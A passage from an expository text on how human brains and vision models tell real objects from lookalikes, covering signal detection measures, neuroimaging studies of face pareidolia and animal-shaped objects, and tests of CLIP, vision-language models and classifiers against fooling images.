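Here $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 95% of the area under the curve lies to the left of a point 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so $z(0.95)$ is 1.645, and $z(0.05)$ is −1.645. The quantity $d'$ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The quantity $c$ is the position of the cut-off. It is zero when the cut-off is halfway between the peaks, and negative when the viewer says "real" too readily.

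In the invented example, 95% of people called the bagel real and 5% called the fooling image real. That gives a $d'$ of 1.645 + 1.645, or about 3.3, and a $c$ of zero. The table compares these values with those of three other invented viewers.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Eager to say "real" | 99% | 17% | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Cautious | 83% | 1% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
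| Says "real" to nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 0.4 | −1.5 |

The eager viewer makes more than three times as many false alarms as the even-handed one but is just as good at telling bagels from lookalikes. The last viewer gets as many hits as the even-handed one but can hardly tell bagels from lookalikes. Moll and Tomasello's three-year-olds pointed to the chocolate bar about two times in three whichever question they heard, so their $d'$ for the difference between the questions would be about zero.

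The same calculation gives a $d'$ of about 2.1 for resemblance, since 70% of people see something bagel-like in the fooling image and 6% do in the noise. For the question about an actual bagel, the $d'$ between the same two images is only about 0.4.

The example here uses one image of each kind and 100 people for convenience, but a real experiment should show each person many images and calculate a $d'$ for each person. With only one image of each kind, we can't separate differences between people from each person's own uncertainty, and the result may depend on one odd picture. The assumption of equal spreads may also be wrong. Confidence ratings can help check it, because each point on the scale acts as a separate cut-off and gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

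A high $d'$ doesn't show how people told the images apart. Bagel photographs look like photographs and fooling images look like computer graphics, so a viewer who knew nothing about bagels could separate them perfectly. The real things and the lookalikes therefore need to match in style, for example photographs of bagels and photographs of ring-shaped cushions. A $d'$ also applies only to the lookalikes tested. Someone with a $d'$ of 3.3 for cushions might have one near zero for good wax bagels.

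### Putting the questions to a machine

An ordinary classifier can't answer either question in words, but researchers can use one of its scores as the evidence. They collect the raw score for "bagel" from many photographs of bagels and lookalikes, choose a cut-off, and count the hits and false alarms. The error rates that Liu and colleagues reported for unfamiliar pictures convert to a $d'$ of roughly 1.6 for softmax confidence and 2.1 for their alternative score. These estimates come from averages, and the unfamiliar pictures were not chosen as lookalikes, so the values for toy ducks or fooling images could be quite different.

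Researchers can also train a small additional program to sort real things from lookalikes using the values inside the network. If it succeeds, the network contains information that separates them, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information when it picks a label. Similarly, a patient's accurate copy of a drawing shows that the patient took in its details, but not that those details led to recognition.

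Researchers can give both of them directly to a vision-language model that answers questions. The work with children suggests some precautions. An earlier answer in the same conversation may influence the next one, so it is safer to ask each question in a new conversation and to vary the order of the options. The model should also get pairs of questions with the same form and obvious answers, like those about the dog and the bird. If it fails these, its mistakes about lookalikes may come from the question format. A model may also be biased toward the phrase "a real bagel", so its hits are hard to interpret without its false alarms.

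Limiting the viewing time has no exact counterpart for a convolutional classifier, which goes through the same fixed steps for every image. If a model can reason in words before it answers, researchers could compare its immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. They also need controls, such as scrambled images, to find out whether colour and texture alone would produce the same answers. If they train a lookalike detector, they should test it on kinds of lookalike that were not in its training data, for instance by training it on toys and testing it on statues. It may have learned only the style of its examples, as AlexNet apparently did with its extra label.

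## How the human brain treats lookalikes

Someone drinking from a cow-shaped mug can say both that it looks like a cow and that it is a mug, but these answers don't show how the person arrived at them. The visual system might separate resemblance from identity from the start. Or it might first respond to the mug much as it would to a cow, in which case the person identifies the object through later judgement. Recordings of brain activity can help distinguish these possibilities because they show roughly where and when the response to a lookalike differs from the response to the real thing.

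Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. It can locate brain activity to within a few millimetres, but blood flow changes so slowly that the result is an average over seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) measure the magnetic and electrical signals of brain cells from outside the head. They can track activity from one millisecond to the next but locate it only roughly.

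### Comparing patterns of activity

In a technique called *decoding*, researchers train a small program to identify from brain activity which kind of image a person is looking at. They then test the program on activity that was not used in training.

Another method compares patterns of similarity. An fMRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and each image produces a pattern of stronger and weaker activity across the cubes in an area. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, researchers calculate the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the two patterns and turn it into a dissimilarity:

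$$d_{ij} = 1 - r_{ij}$$

Identical patterns have a dissimilarity of 0, and unrelated ones have 1. The researchers then check how well the full list of dissimilarities matches an ideal list, in which pairs from the same group have 0 and all other pairs have 1. The table gives an invented example with three images. "Animacy" here means being a living animal.

| Pair | Measured (invented) | Grouped by appearance | Grouped by animacy |
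|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and cow mug | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow mug and plain mug | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow and plain mug | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The measured column correlates at 0.96 with the appearance column and at −0.24 with the animacy column, so this imaginary brain area groups the cow mug with the cow. Real studies use hundreds of pairs, and noise makes the correlations much lower.

The same calculation works for MEG sensors, people's ratings and the numbers inside a neural network, so researchers can compare a brain with a network without knowing which cells correspond to which parts of the network. A good match shows that the two group the images similarly, but it doesn't show which features produce the grouping.

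### Faces in objects that have none

Face pareidolia is the experience of seeing a face in an object that has none, such as an electrical outlet. The outlet resembles a face but does not appear to be a real one. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) used 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces, 32 of similar objects without them and 32 of human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in the images on a scale from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 6.3 for the objects with illusory faces, 0.7 for the similar objects and 10.0 for the human faces.

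In the fMRI experiment, 16 people saw each photograph for 0.3 seconds and judged whether it was tilted left or right, so the task gave them no reason to look for faces. The researchers examined two areas that respond strongly to faces, one that responds to objects and one that responds to scenes. Decoding separated human faces from objects in all four areas, but it reliably separated objects with illusory faces from the matched objects only in the two face areas.

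The effect was small. The published statistics imply that the decoder was right about 52% of the time for illusory faces in the face areas, compared with 50% for guessing. For human faces against ordinary objects, it was right about 66% of the time in one of those areas, the fusiform face area. In the object area, it was right about 51% of the time for illusory faces, so the experiment is only weak evidence that illusory faces affect the face areas alone.

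The MEG experiment, with 22 people, tested how quickly the brain responds to an illusory face. People might see a face in an outlet because a fast face detector responds to the layout of the holes, or because they look at the outlet for a while and reinterpret the holes as eyes. The results favour the fast detector. Decoding distinguished illusory faces from matched objects most accurately about 160 milliseconds after the image appeared, at the same time as the first peak for human faces. At that point, objects with illusory faces produced activity closer to the human-face pattern than the matched objects did. By about 260 milliseconds, the activity patterns for the two sets of objects had grouped together, apart from those for human faces.

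Wardle and colleagues describe this as a face-detection error that the brain quickly resolves. But they point out that people go on seeing the face long after the first few hundred milliseconds, so whatever changes by 260 milliseconds doesn't stop the outlet from looking like a face.

The early response to illusory faces is also only partly face-like. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that activity for illusory faces moved briefly towards the pattern for faces but stayed closer to the pattern for objects. They compared the same MEG data with two ideal groupings, one that put illusory faces with real faces and one that put them with objects. The match with the face grouping peaked at 165 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.08, and the match with the object grouping peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. The object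 grouping was always the better match from 130 milliseconds onwards.

Gupta and Dobs also trained five neural networks of the same design on different tasks, none of which involved illusory faces. Networks trained to categorise objects responded to illusory faces partly as they did to real ones, even without specific training on faces (though many ordinary photographs of objects include faces). Networks trained to tell individual people apart, but not to categorise objects, showed little of this response. A fast, loose response to face-like layouts may therefore be a by-product of learning to recognise many kinds of thing.

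### Recordings from inside the brain

Doctors sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, used such electrodes in 44 patients to record from 2,695 sites on the underside of the brain, where visual areas respond to objects and faces. The patients saw six images a second. Most were ordinary objects, but every sixth image was a human face in some sequences and a face-like object in others. A site that responds differently to the sixth image shows a once-per-second rhythm, which is easy to pick out from the background.

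Of the 182 sites that distinguished face-like objects from other objects, 162 (89%) also distinguished human faces. But only about a fifth of the 753 sites that responded to human faces also responded to face-like objects. At the shared sites, the response to face-like objects was about 27% as strong as the response to faces. Sites that responded strongly to one also tended to respond strongly to the other. The correlation was 0.66, and noise in the recordings limited the highest possible value to about 0.75.

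Responses to human faces and face-like objects also began at similar times. In the part of the brain with the strongest responses, activity began about 126 milliseconds after a face appeared and 136 milliseconds after a face-like object did, a difference too small to be reliable. The response to face-like objects lasted until about 600 milliseconds. This is compatible with the shift Wardle and colleagues found by 260 milliseconds, because a brain site can still respond differently to a face-like outlet than to other objects even if the overall pattern of activity is closer to the pattern for an object than for a face.

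These recordings make it hard to argue that people see faces in objects only through slow reinterpretation. But each site averages the activity of millions of cells, so separate neighbouring groups could be responding to faces and to face-like objects. The patients had to watch a small cross for colour changes, and nobody asked them whether they saw a face. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that the average response may have been weaker because the patients saw faces in the objects only some of the time.

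In *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024) recorded MEG while showing 22 men face-like images, either upright or upside down, and asked on every trial whether they saw a face. The men reported a face for 58% of upright images and 36% of inverted ones. In the first 0.3 seconds, gamma activity (rhythms faster than about 30 cycles a second) did not differ between images the men saw as faces and images they did not. A difference appeared only between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds.

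This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Failing to find an early difference in one kind of rhythm is weak evidence that no difference exists. The comparison was also different. An image that someone did not see as a face on a given trial might still have had two dark spots above a line, while Wardle and colleagues chose matched objects without such features. The results would be consistent if the early response depends on face-like features, whether or not the person reports a face, and the report depends on later activity. Some of the late activity may also come from making the decision or from an emotional reaction to the face.

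### Cow mugs and duck kettles

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, tested lookalikes that resemble whole animals. They used nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and a version of that object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. Across the 351 possible pairs of pictures, the pattern of similarity expected if lookalikes are grouped with animals is almost unrelated to the pattern expected if they are grouped with objects (a correlation of 0.07), so a brain area could easily match one and not the other.

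Participants in the fMRI scanner answered two questions in separate runs: "does this image depict a living animal?" and "does this image look like an animal?" The correct answers for a cow mug are no and yes. Outside the scanner, participants arranged all the pictures on a screen by how similar they seemed, using whatever standard they liked. The researchers also analysed two classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, by comparing the 1,000 raw scores each network gave each picture.

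| | Match with grouping by animacy | Match with grouping by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People considered both what the things looked like and what they were, but gave more weight to what they were. The networks grouped cow mugs with mugs and showed no sign of grouping them with cows. In the participants' brains, however, activity in the ventral visual cortex, which runs along the underside of the brain and is important for identifying objects, matched the grouping by appearance better. This was true even while participants were answering the question about living animals, which required them to class the cow mug with the plain one.

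The front part of this region separated lookalikes from real animals, but by much less than it separated lookalikes from ordinary objects. The back part did not reliably separate lookalikes from animals. In the front part, activity for a cow mug was closer to activity for a cow than for other animals, but not reliably closer to activity for a plain mug than for other objects, so activity there showed which animal the mug resembled but gave little sign that it was a mug.

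Bracci and colleagues then searched the whole brain and found no area where grouping by animacy was the better match. Yet the participants could say that a cow mug is not a living animal, so their brains must have held that information, and the search evidently missed it. The results for visual cortex therefore show which grouping dominates the activity that fMRI can measure, not that information about identity is absent.

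In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) timed the effect by showing the same pictures to 30 people during EEG. Decoding separated lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well as it separated animals from ordinary objects, and both results first peaked just after 100 milliseconds. From about 80 to 272 milliseconds, decoding was mostly much worse at separating lookalikes from animals. The advantage of grouping by appearance was clearest between 160 and 200 milliseconds. After that, the brain's response to lookalikes shifted to about midway between its responses to animals and to objects.

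The question participants were answering mattered only in this later period. When they judged whether the pictures looked like animals, grouping by appearance remained the better match, but when they judged whether the pictures showed living animals, the two groupings matched equally well. Participants answered about 700 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They correctly said that the lookalikes were not living animals on about 93% of the trials with a recorded response.

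This order of events suggests that vision responds to resemblance first and that information about identity becomes stronger later. It doesn't suggest that people briefly mistake the mug for a cow. A cow mug looks like a cow, but hardly anyone would say that it looks to be one. If the mug still evokes an activity pattern close to a cow's, then a similar pattern in this part of the brain is evidence that something looks like an animal, but doesn't show that it looks to be one.

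Resemblance shifts the brain's response much more for a cow-shaped mug than for an outlet that seems to have a face. The mug's activity pattern is for a time closer to a cow's than to an ordinary mug's, while the outlet's stays closer to an object's than to a face's. One reason may be that the mug has a head, eyes and legs, whereas the outlet shares only a rough layout with a face. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* supports this explanation, finding that the apparent scale of animacy in occipitotemporal cortex reflects how much animals resemble human faces and bodies. But appearance may not explain everything. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, found that visual features and the degree to which people regard an animal as an agent, something that acts for itself, each explained a separate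 part of the scale.

### Whether the network knows what the mug is

Human visual cortex responds to an animal-shaped mug according to its animal appearance, whereas the classifier groups it with other mugs. This contradicts the intuition that machines detect only appearances while people recognize what things are.

But a cow mug also looks like a mug. It has a handle, an opening and perhaps a glaze, and a program that responded only to these features would group it correctly without any information about what a mug is for or whether cows are alive. A cow mug therefore can't show whether a network uses more than appearance, because its mug features are as visible as its cow features. A good wax apple would be a harder test, since hardly anything visible distinguishes it from a real apple.

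The networks' training also encouraged this grouping. ImageNet has a label for coffee mugs, so a network trained to apply it to mugs of many colours and decorations learns to disregard decoration. In VGG-19, the match with the grouping by appearance rose to about 0.20 in the later layers, then fell to zero in the last ones. The network seems to have detected some of the resemblance to animals and then lost it before assigning a label.

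In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the difference between networks and brains. They measured how AlexNet grouped 99 pictures, 33 each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects. Then they retrained its last two layers in various ways and examined other versions of the network, along with the vision-language model CLIP.

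| Network | Match with grouping lookalikes with objects | Match with grouping lookalikes with animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained to class lookalikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Retrained to class lookalikes as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Trained on pictures with misleading textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
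| Trained on categories common in daily life | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| With added feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Reliance on texture can't be the main reason AlexNet groups a glazed, cow-shaped mug with other mugs. The cow mug does have the texture of a mug, and standard AlexNet often relies on texture. When the shape and texture of a picture point to different objects, it chooses by texture about 57% of the time, while people rely more on shape. But training AlexNet on pictures with misleading textures cut this to about 23% and hardly changed how it grouped lookalikes. The network could still be using other visible signs of a mug, such as the handle.

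Another possible explanation is feedback, the signals that later visual areas in the brain send back to earlier ones. A standard classifier passes information in only one direction. Chen and colleagues argue that the resemblance to animals appears too early in the brain for feedback to be responsible. Results from the version of AlexNet with feedback connections support their argument, although that version is only one way of building such a network.

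Only explicit training on lookalikes made AlexNet group them with animals. The retrained network also better matched activity in the front part of ventral visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.18 instead of 0.08. Its score of 0.57 is less informative because the retrained network had only two outputs, so the method could rate any two pictures only as completely alike or completely opposite. The score mainly reflects how the network labelled new lookalikes, which it had been trained to group with animals.

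Duyck and colleagues reversed the grouping by changing only the last two layers of AlexNet, so the earlier layers must already have contained enough information to sort lookalikes either way. Which way the network sorted them depended on the labels it had learned. This counts against the idea that standard AlexNet groups the cow mug with mugs because it recognizes that the mug isn't alive.

People's tendency to group lookalikes with real animals may also depend on training. Many children see toy animals and animal-shaped objects before they see the real animals, and adults call a toy cow "a cow". Duyck and colleagues think this experience is the most likely source of the tendency, but they note that evolution could also have produced it, because treating a doubtful shape as an animal is often safer than overlooking a predator. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, since training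 a network could represent either childhood learning or evolution.

CLIP was the only untreated network in the table that grouped lookalikes about equally with animals and objects. A caption-writing program based on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it". Its captions mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine lookalikes that Bracci and colleagues used, but one described a large owl sitting on a table. Even when a network detects both the resemblance and the object, it may get the relationship between them wrong.

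These results are encouraging for Zhou and Firestone's proposal in one respect, because they show that a classifier can have information that separates real animals from things that merely look like them, even though it outputs only a list of scores. They don't show that it has such information about fooling images. Unlike a cow mug, a golden blob has no correct label on the list and no visible features that would support one.

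### One picture of a dog or a boot

Cows and mugs differ in many visible ways, so a brain response that separates them may depend on curves and textures rather than the category itself. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes experiments in which Long and colleagues distorted pictures of animals and objects until people could no longer identify them. The distorted pictures kept their rough form and local texture, and they still produced the usual large-scale layout of animal and object responses in visual cortex. Visual features alone can therefore produce much of what looks like a response to a category.

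Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, did the reverse by keeping the features and changing the category. They used an image generator to make *visual anagrams*, pictures that show something different when rotated. A picture of a dog, for example, becomes a boot after a quarter turn. The two images in each pair therefore have exactly the same pixels. The six pairs were dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat.

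The first two of the eight experiments tested memory. Participants saw five pictures for one second and, after a three-second gap, had to say which one had changed. A rabbit might become a dog or a boot, and the boot was the dog picture rotated. In one experiment, participants matched the pictures to names before the memory test. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when the change crossed between animals and objects, although nobody had mentioned that distinction to them. In the other experiment, which skipped the matching, the difference was 4.7 points, so the names were not responsible.

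Four more experiments tested visual search. Participants saw a target picture and then looked for it among others. They found a dog faster among objects than among other animals, and a boot faster among animals than among other objects. The advantage was 108 and 124 milliseconds when they had to locate the target, and 94 and 79 milliseconds when they had to say whether it was there. It was already present in the first ten trials of each kind, so participants are unlikely to have learned it during the task.

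Rotation does change one feature, orientation. If most of the animals were upright and most of the objects were wide, participants could have searched by outline. In the seventh experiment, 145 people therefore searched among silhouettes as well as pictures. Boger and Firestone made each silhouette by filling in the area that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the picture. The silhouettes kept the proportions and orientation of the originals but looked like blobs. The advantage was 76 milliseconds for the pictures and 2 milliseconds for the silhouettes, which was no different from zero.

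In the last experiment, 30 people searched among the pictures and among written words such as "dog" and "boot". The pictures gave an advantage of 114 milliseconds, but the words gave none. This suggests that the effect depends on seeing the pictures, because the words should have helped too if thinking of the word "dog" were enough to make a dog stand out among boats and sofas. However, people can also search for a word by its letters without paying much attention to its meaning.

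These are good reasons to think that category affects fast visual processing and is not just something people work out afterwards. However, the silhouettes leave out all the lines and shading inside the outline, so they can't rule out an effect of the orientation of those details.

Turning the picture also changes the solid shape it appears to show. In one orientation the viewer sees a body with a head and legs, and in the other a sole and an ankle. Anyone who thinks people see only shapes and colours, as Byrne might, could say that the dog and the boot appear to have different three-dimensional shapes and that participants searched for those. The experiments show that perception depends on more than the features of the flat image, but they can't show whether the extra element is the category "animal" or a shape typical of animals. Boger and Firestone raise another alternative, that participants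 may have been separating natural things from manufactured ones, because every animal in the set is natural and every object is manufactured. They suggest repeating the experiments with rocks, trees and lakes, which are natural but not animals.

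## Whether vision models can tell an object from a lookalike

Unlike AlexNet, vision-language models can process a description such as "an object that looks like a bagel", so researchers can now test whether a network will distinguish real objects from lookalikes when it has words for the difference. To do this, the model also needs internal information that separates the two, and it must use that information reliably when it answers.

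### Real animals and lookalikes in CLIP

Cohen and colleagues collected about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories, including dogs, spiders, cars and houses. About 500 show real examples and 700 show lookalikes. They named the collection RoLA, for "Real or LookAlike", and varied the materials, colours and lighting so that toy alligators, for example, could not all be identified as toys by a single shade of green.

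CLIP turns each picture or description into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture as the real thing or a lookalike, the researchers compared its embedding with those of two descriptions and chose the closer one. The best pair of descriptions was "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog", with "dog" changed to suit the category. This pair classified 81% of pictures correctly, compared with about 58% for always answering "lookalike".

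Small changes in the wording of the descriptions greatly affected how well CLIP told objects from lookalikes. With "A photo of a dog pareidolia" as the lookalike description, accuracy fell to 59%, hardly better than giving the same answer every time.

The researchers then looked for the distinction in the pictures' embeddings, without relying on words. They calculated a *direction*, a list of 512 numbers that describes how embeddings typically change between real things and lookalikes:

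1. Average the embeddings of all the real dogs, position by position.
2. Average the embeddings of all the dog lookalikes in the same way.
3. Subtract the average for real dogs from the average for lookalikes.
4. Do the same for the other categories and average the differences.

When testing a category, they left it out of the last step. For category $k$ out of $K$ categories, the calculation is

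$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{lookalike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{d}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} d_i$$

where $\bar{e}$ is an average embedding and $\hat{d}^{(-k)}$ is the direction used to test category $k$.

In an invented example with two numbers per picture, real dogs average (0.9, 0.1) and dog lookalikes (0.8, 0.5), a difference of (−0.1, 0.4). Real cars average (0.2, 0.2) and car lookalikes (0.3, 0.6), a difference of (0.1, 0.4). The average of the two differences is the direction (0, 0.4). Averaging cancels the changes specific to dogs or cars and keeps the change they share. The score for a picture of a spider is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A picture at (0.5, 0.7) scores 0.28 and one at (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.04, so a cut-off between the two would classify the first as a lookalike and the second as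 real.

The direction alone sorted 88% of the RoLA pictures correctly. Accuracy reached about 95% when the researchers mixed the direction with the embedding of a single description, giving about three-quarters of the weight to the direction. They tried several cut-offs and mixtures and reported the best, so these figures are probably a little too high.

Mixing in the direction also raised accuracy with the weak descriptions ("dog pareidolia" and its equivalents) from 61% to 94%. The pictures' embeddings had not changed, so they must already have contained the information that separated the pictures, and the model had failed to use it with the original wording. The hopeful reading of "if they could" is therefore right, at least for these pictures.

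It is less clear what that information is about. A pencil drawing differs visibly from a photograph, and a plastic toy is often shinier than an animal. The direction may reflect signs of drawing and manufacture, which would separate most of these pictures without revealing whether something looks to be a dog. Leaving out a category shows that a difference learned from dogs and cars also applies to spiders, but not that one learned from toys applies to statues, because the other categories contain the same sorts of lookalike. The researchers also didn't test fooling images, so their results don't show whether CLIP could tell that a golden blob only resembles a bagel.

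CLIP was less reliable at finding lookalikes in a large collection of web pictures. The researchers searched for each category with descriptions like those above, and online workers judged the five best matches. With descriptions such as "an image of an object that looks like a dog", about 46% of the results were suitable lookalikes, and a shift along the direction raised this to 60%. For searches such as "a photo of a real dog", a shift raised the share of suitable results from 66% to 83%.

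Moving an embedding along this direction can also change what a model writes. A captioning program that works from CLIP's embeddings described one photograph as a cat sitting on the floor. When the researchers moved the embedding far enough towards the lookalikes, the caption mentioned a "ceramic cat". The program could evidently express the distinction in words, although the new caption was false because the photograph showed a real cat.

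### Animals in clouds

Clouds are a cleaner test of resemblance than toys, since a cloud that looks like a horse is seldom mistaken for one. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) tested CLIP and the object detector OneFormer on 250 clouds cut from 50 photographs of the sky. Neither found an animal in any of them, although people saw animals in some. That is the correct answer if the question is whether the picture contains an animal, though the researchers call it a failure. Unlike AlexNet, which always had to give a label, a detector that can report that it found no object leaves the resemblance out of its answer.

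The researchers used an image generator to make each cloud look more like each of nine animals. They kept a result only if OneFormer detected the animal and the picture still closely matched the original cloud. Of 2,250 attempts, 60 passed, from 23 different clouds. The animals in these 60 corresponded well to the ones people reported in the unaltered clouds. The amount a cloud must change before a detector responds therefore gives some information about what the cloud looks like, though much of that information may come from the image generator.

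### Faces in things

Illusory faces allow a larger comparison between people and machines. For *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) built FacesInThings, a collection of 5,000 web pictures. They searched for phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures containing real human or animal faces, and recorded each illusory face's location and the impression it gave. Annotators rated 31% of the faces as hard to spot and judged 47% to be accidental rather than designed. According to the acknowledgements, one person spent hundreds of hours annotating, so the descriptions may depend heavily on a few people's impressions.

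The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, a program that finds human faces in photographs. They measured performance by average precision, a score out of 100% that rewards finding the marked faces and penalises false detections. The table shows the scores after extra training on different kinds of face.

| Extra training | Smaller version (MobileNet) | Larger version (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
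| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This holds for the larger version of the detector, but for the smaller one the figure is under a third (6.9 of 24.1 points). They suggest that people see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people.

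A detector with a single output for "face" has a problem like AlexNet's. When shown an electrical outlet that resembles a face, it can either miss the resemblance or give the outlet the same label as a person. Its internal values for the outlet and the person can still differ. In the version trained on both animal and illusory faces, those values tended to group illusory faces with animal faces and apart from human ones, though some of that separation may come from differences between the picture collections.

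The researchers also calculated when random patterns should produce faces. Suppose a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region, with no misplaced features. If each kind of feature appears at random an average of $\lambda$ times per region, the probability that one region contains exactly one correct feature and none of the other three is $\lambda e^{-4\lambda}$. For all four regions it is

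$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The chance of a face appearing by accident is greatest when $\lambda$ is one-quarter, and even then it is only about 1 in 14,000. A blank wall has too few features to make a face, and gravel has too many. In an experiment with random noise, both people and the specially trained detectors found the most faces at a middling level of complexity. This is weak evidence that they recognize faces in the same way, because the calculation predicts a peak for any system that checks for several features in fixed places.

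Gupta and Dobs tested this more directly by covering parts of each illusory face and measuring the effect on how their five networks classified it. In the network trained both to tell individual people apart and to categorise objects, about 72% of the eye region supported the answer "face". In the other four, the figure was between 42% and 52%, and three of them relied more on the mouth. Earlier research suggests that people rely mostly on the eyes. Two networks can therefore both classify an outlet as a face while using different features, as the critics of Zhou and Firestone would expect.

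### Answering "human" when the face has gone

A model that calls an outlet a human face may be responding to its face-like layout or to something else. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, removed the layout and checked whether the answer changed. They gave six models pictures from FacesInThings and five options: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Their main comparison used 400 illusory faces that annotators had read as something other than human.

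Each face had three controls from the same photograph. One was a piece of the background, another was the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and the last was a plain patch of the region's average colour. If a model answers "human" because of the layout, it should do so more often for the intact region than for any of the controls. The researchers call this difference *pareidolic selectivity*:

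$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{region}} - p_c$$

Here $p$ is the share of "human" answers and $c$ is one of the controls. The table gives those shares when the options were defined as kinds of face, such as "a human face", and "other" as "none of the above".

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
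| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT-B/16 (no text) | 5% | 9% | 8% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face and Qwen2-VL's did not. For Qwen2-VL, $\Delta_c$ for the plain patch is about −49 percentage points. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 plain patches freely, it described a person every time. With no picture at all, it still answered "human" and described someone standing in a room with a white wall, so these answers must have come from the question and the model's own tendencies.

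The prompt's wording could create or remove the effect of the face. When LLaVA-1.5 was given only the names of the options, it answered "human" for 11% of the regions and 17% of the backgrounds. When the prompt mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, it answered "human" for 96% of the regions and every plain patch. The wider definition might justify that answer for the regions, but not for the plain patches.

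CLIP's results also show that adding "none of the above" doesn't necessarily let a model reject the other options. CLIP picks whichever description best matches the picture, and "none of the above" doesn't describe how anything looks. In a larger test of 4,536 regions, the smaller version of CLIP put only 0.5% of the shuffled pictures under "other". The researchers then used several descriptions for each option, with "other" covering things like "a texture or pattern that is not a face". Given this concrete alternative, CLIP put 98% of the plain patches and 62% of the shuffled pictures under "other", including pictures it had previously called human.

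Annotators marked a face in every one of these photographs, but RetinaFace detected a face in only about 1% of the marked regions. Chen and colleagues argue that several of the models treat faces as human by default. Even LLaVA-1.5 labeled about 45% of the faces that people read as animals "human". The annotators' categories are not sharply defined, though, and the option "a human face" is as ambiguous as the question "What does this look like?" in the child studies. LLaVA-1.5 might still have denied that a person was present if the researchers had asked.

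SmolVLM came closest to separating real faces from lookalikes. It labelled 93% of photographs of real faces "human", but only 5% of illusory faces. It labelled nearly nine in ten illusory faces "other", however, so its answers seldom reflected their resemblance to real ones. SmolVLM has about as many parameters as Qwen2-VL, so size doesn't explain the difference between their results. All six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

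### Letting a classifier reject an image

An ordinary classifier can also avoid a bad match if it has an extra label for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues had some success adding one to AlexNet in the 2010s. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the test with AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The last is a transformer, a newer design that relates patches across the whole image. *SPOOF* also introduced a faster search that produces almost blank fooling images, with only a few percent of the pixels changed.

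The researchers added a "fooling" label to each network, retrained it with examples of fooling images, and then made new images to fool the retrained network. The table gives the median confidence in the intended label before and after retraining.

| Kind of fooling image | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | 91% → 84% | 52% → 60% | 79% → 75% |
| Static | 99.9% → 99.7% | 80% → 3% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
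| Almost blank | 97% → 97% | 98% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

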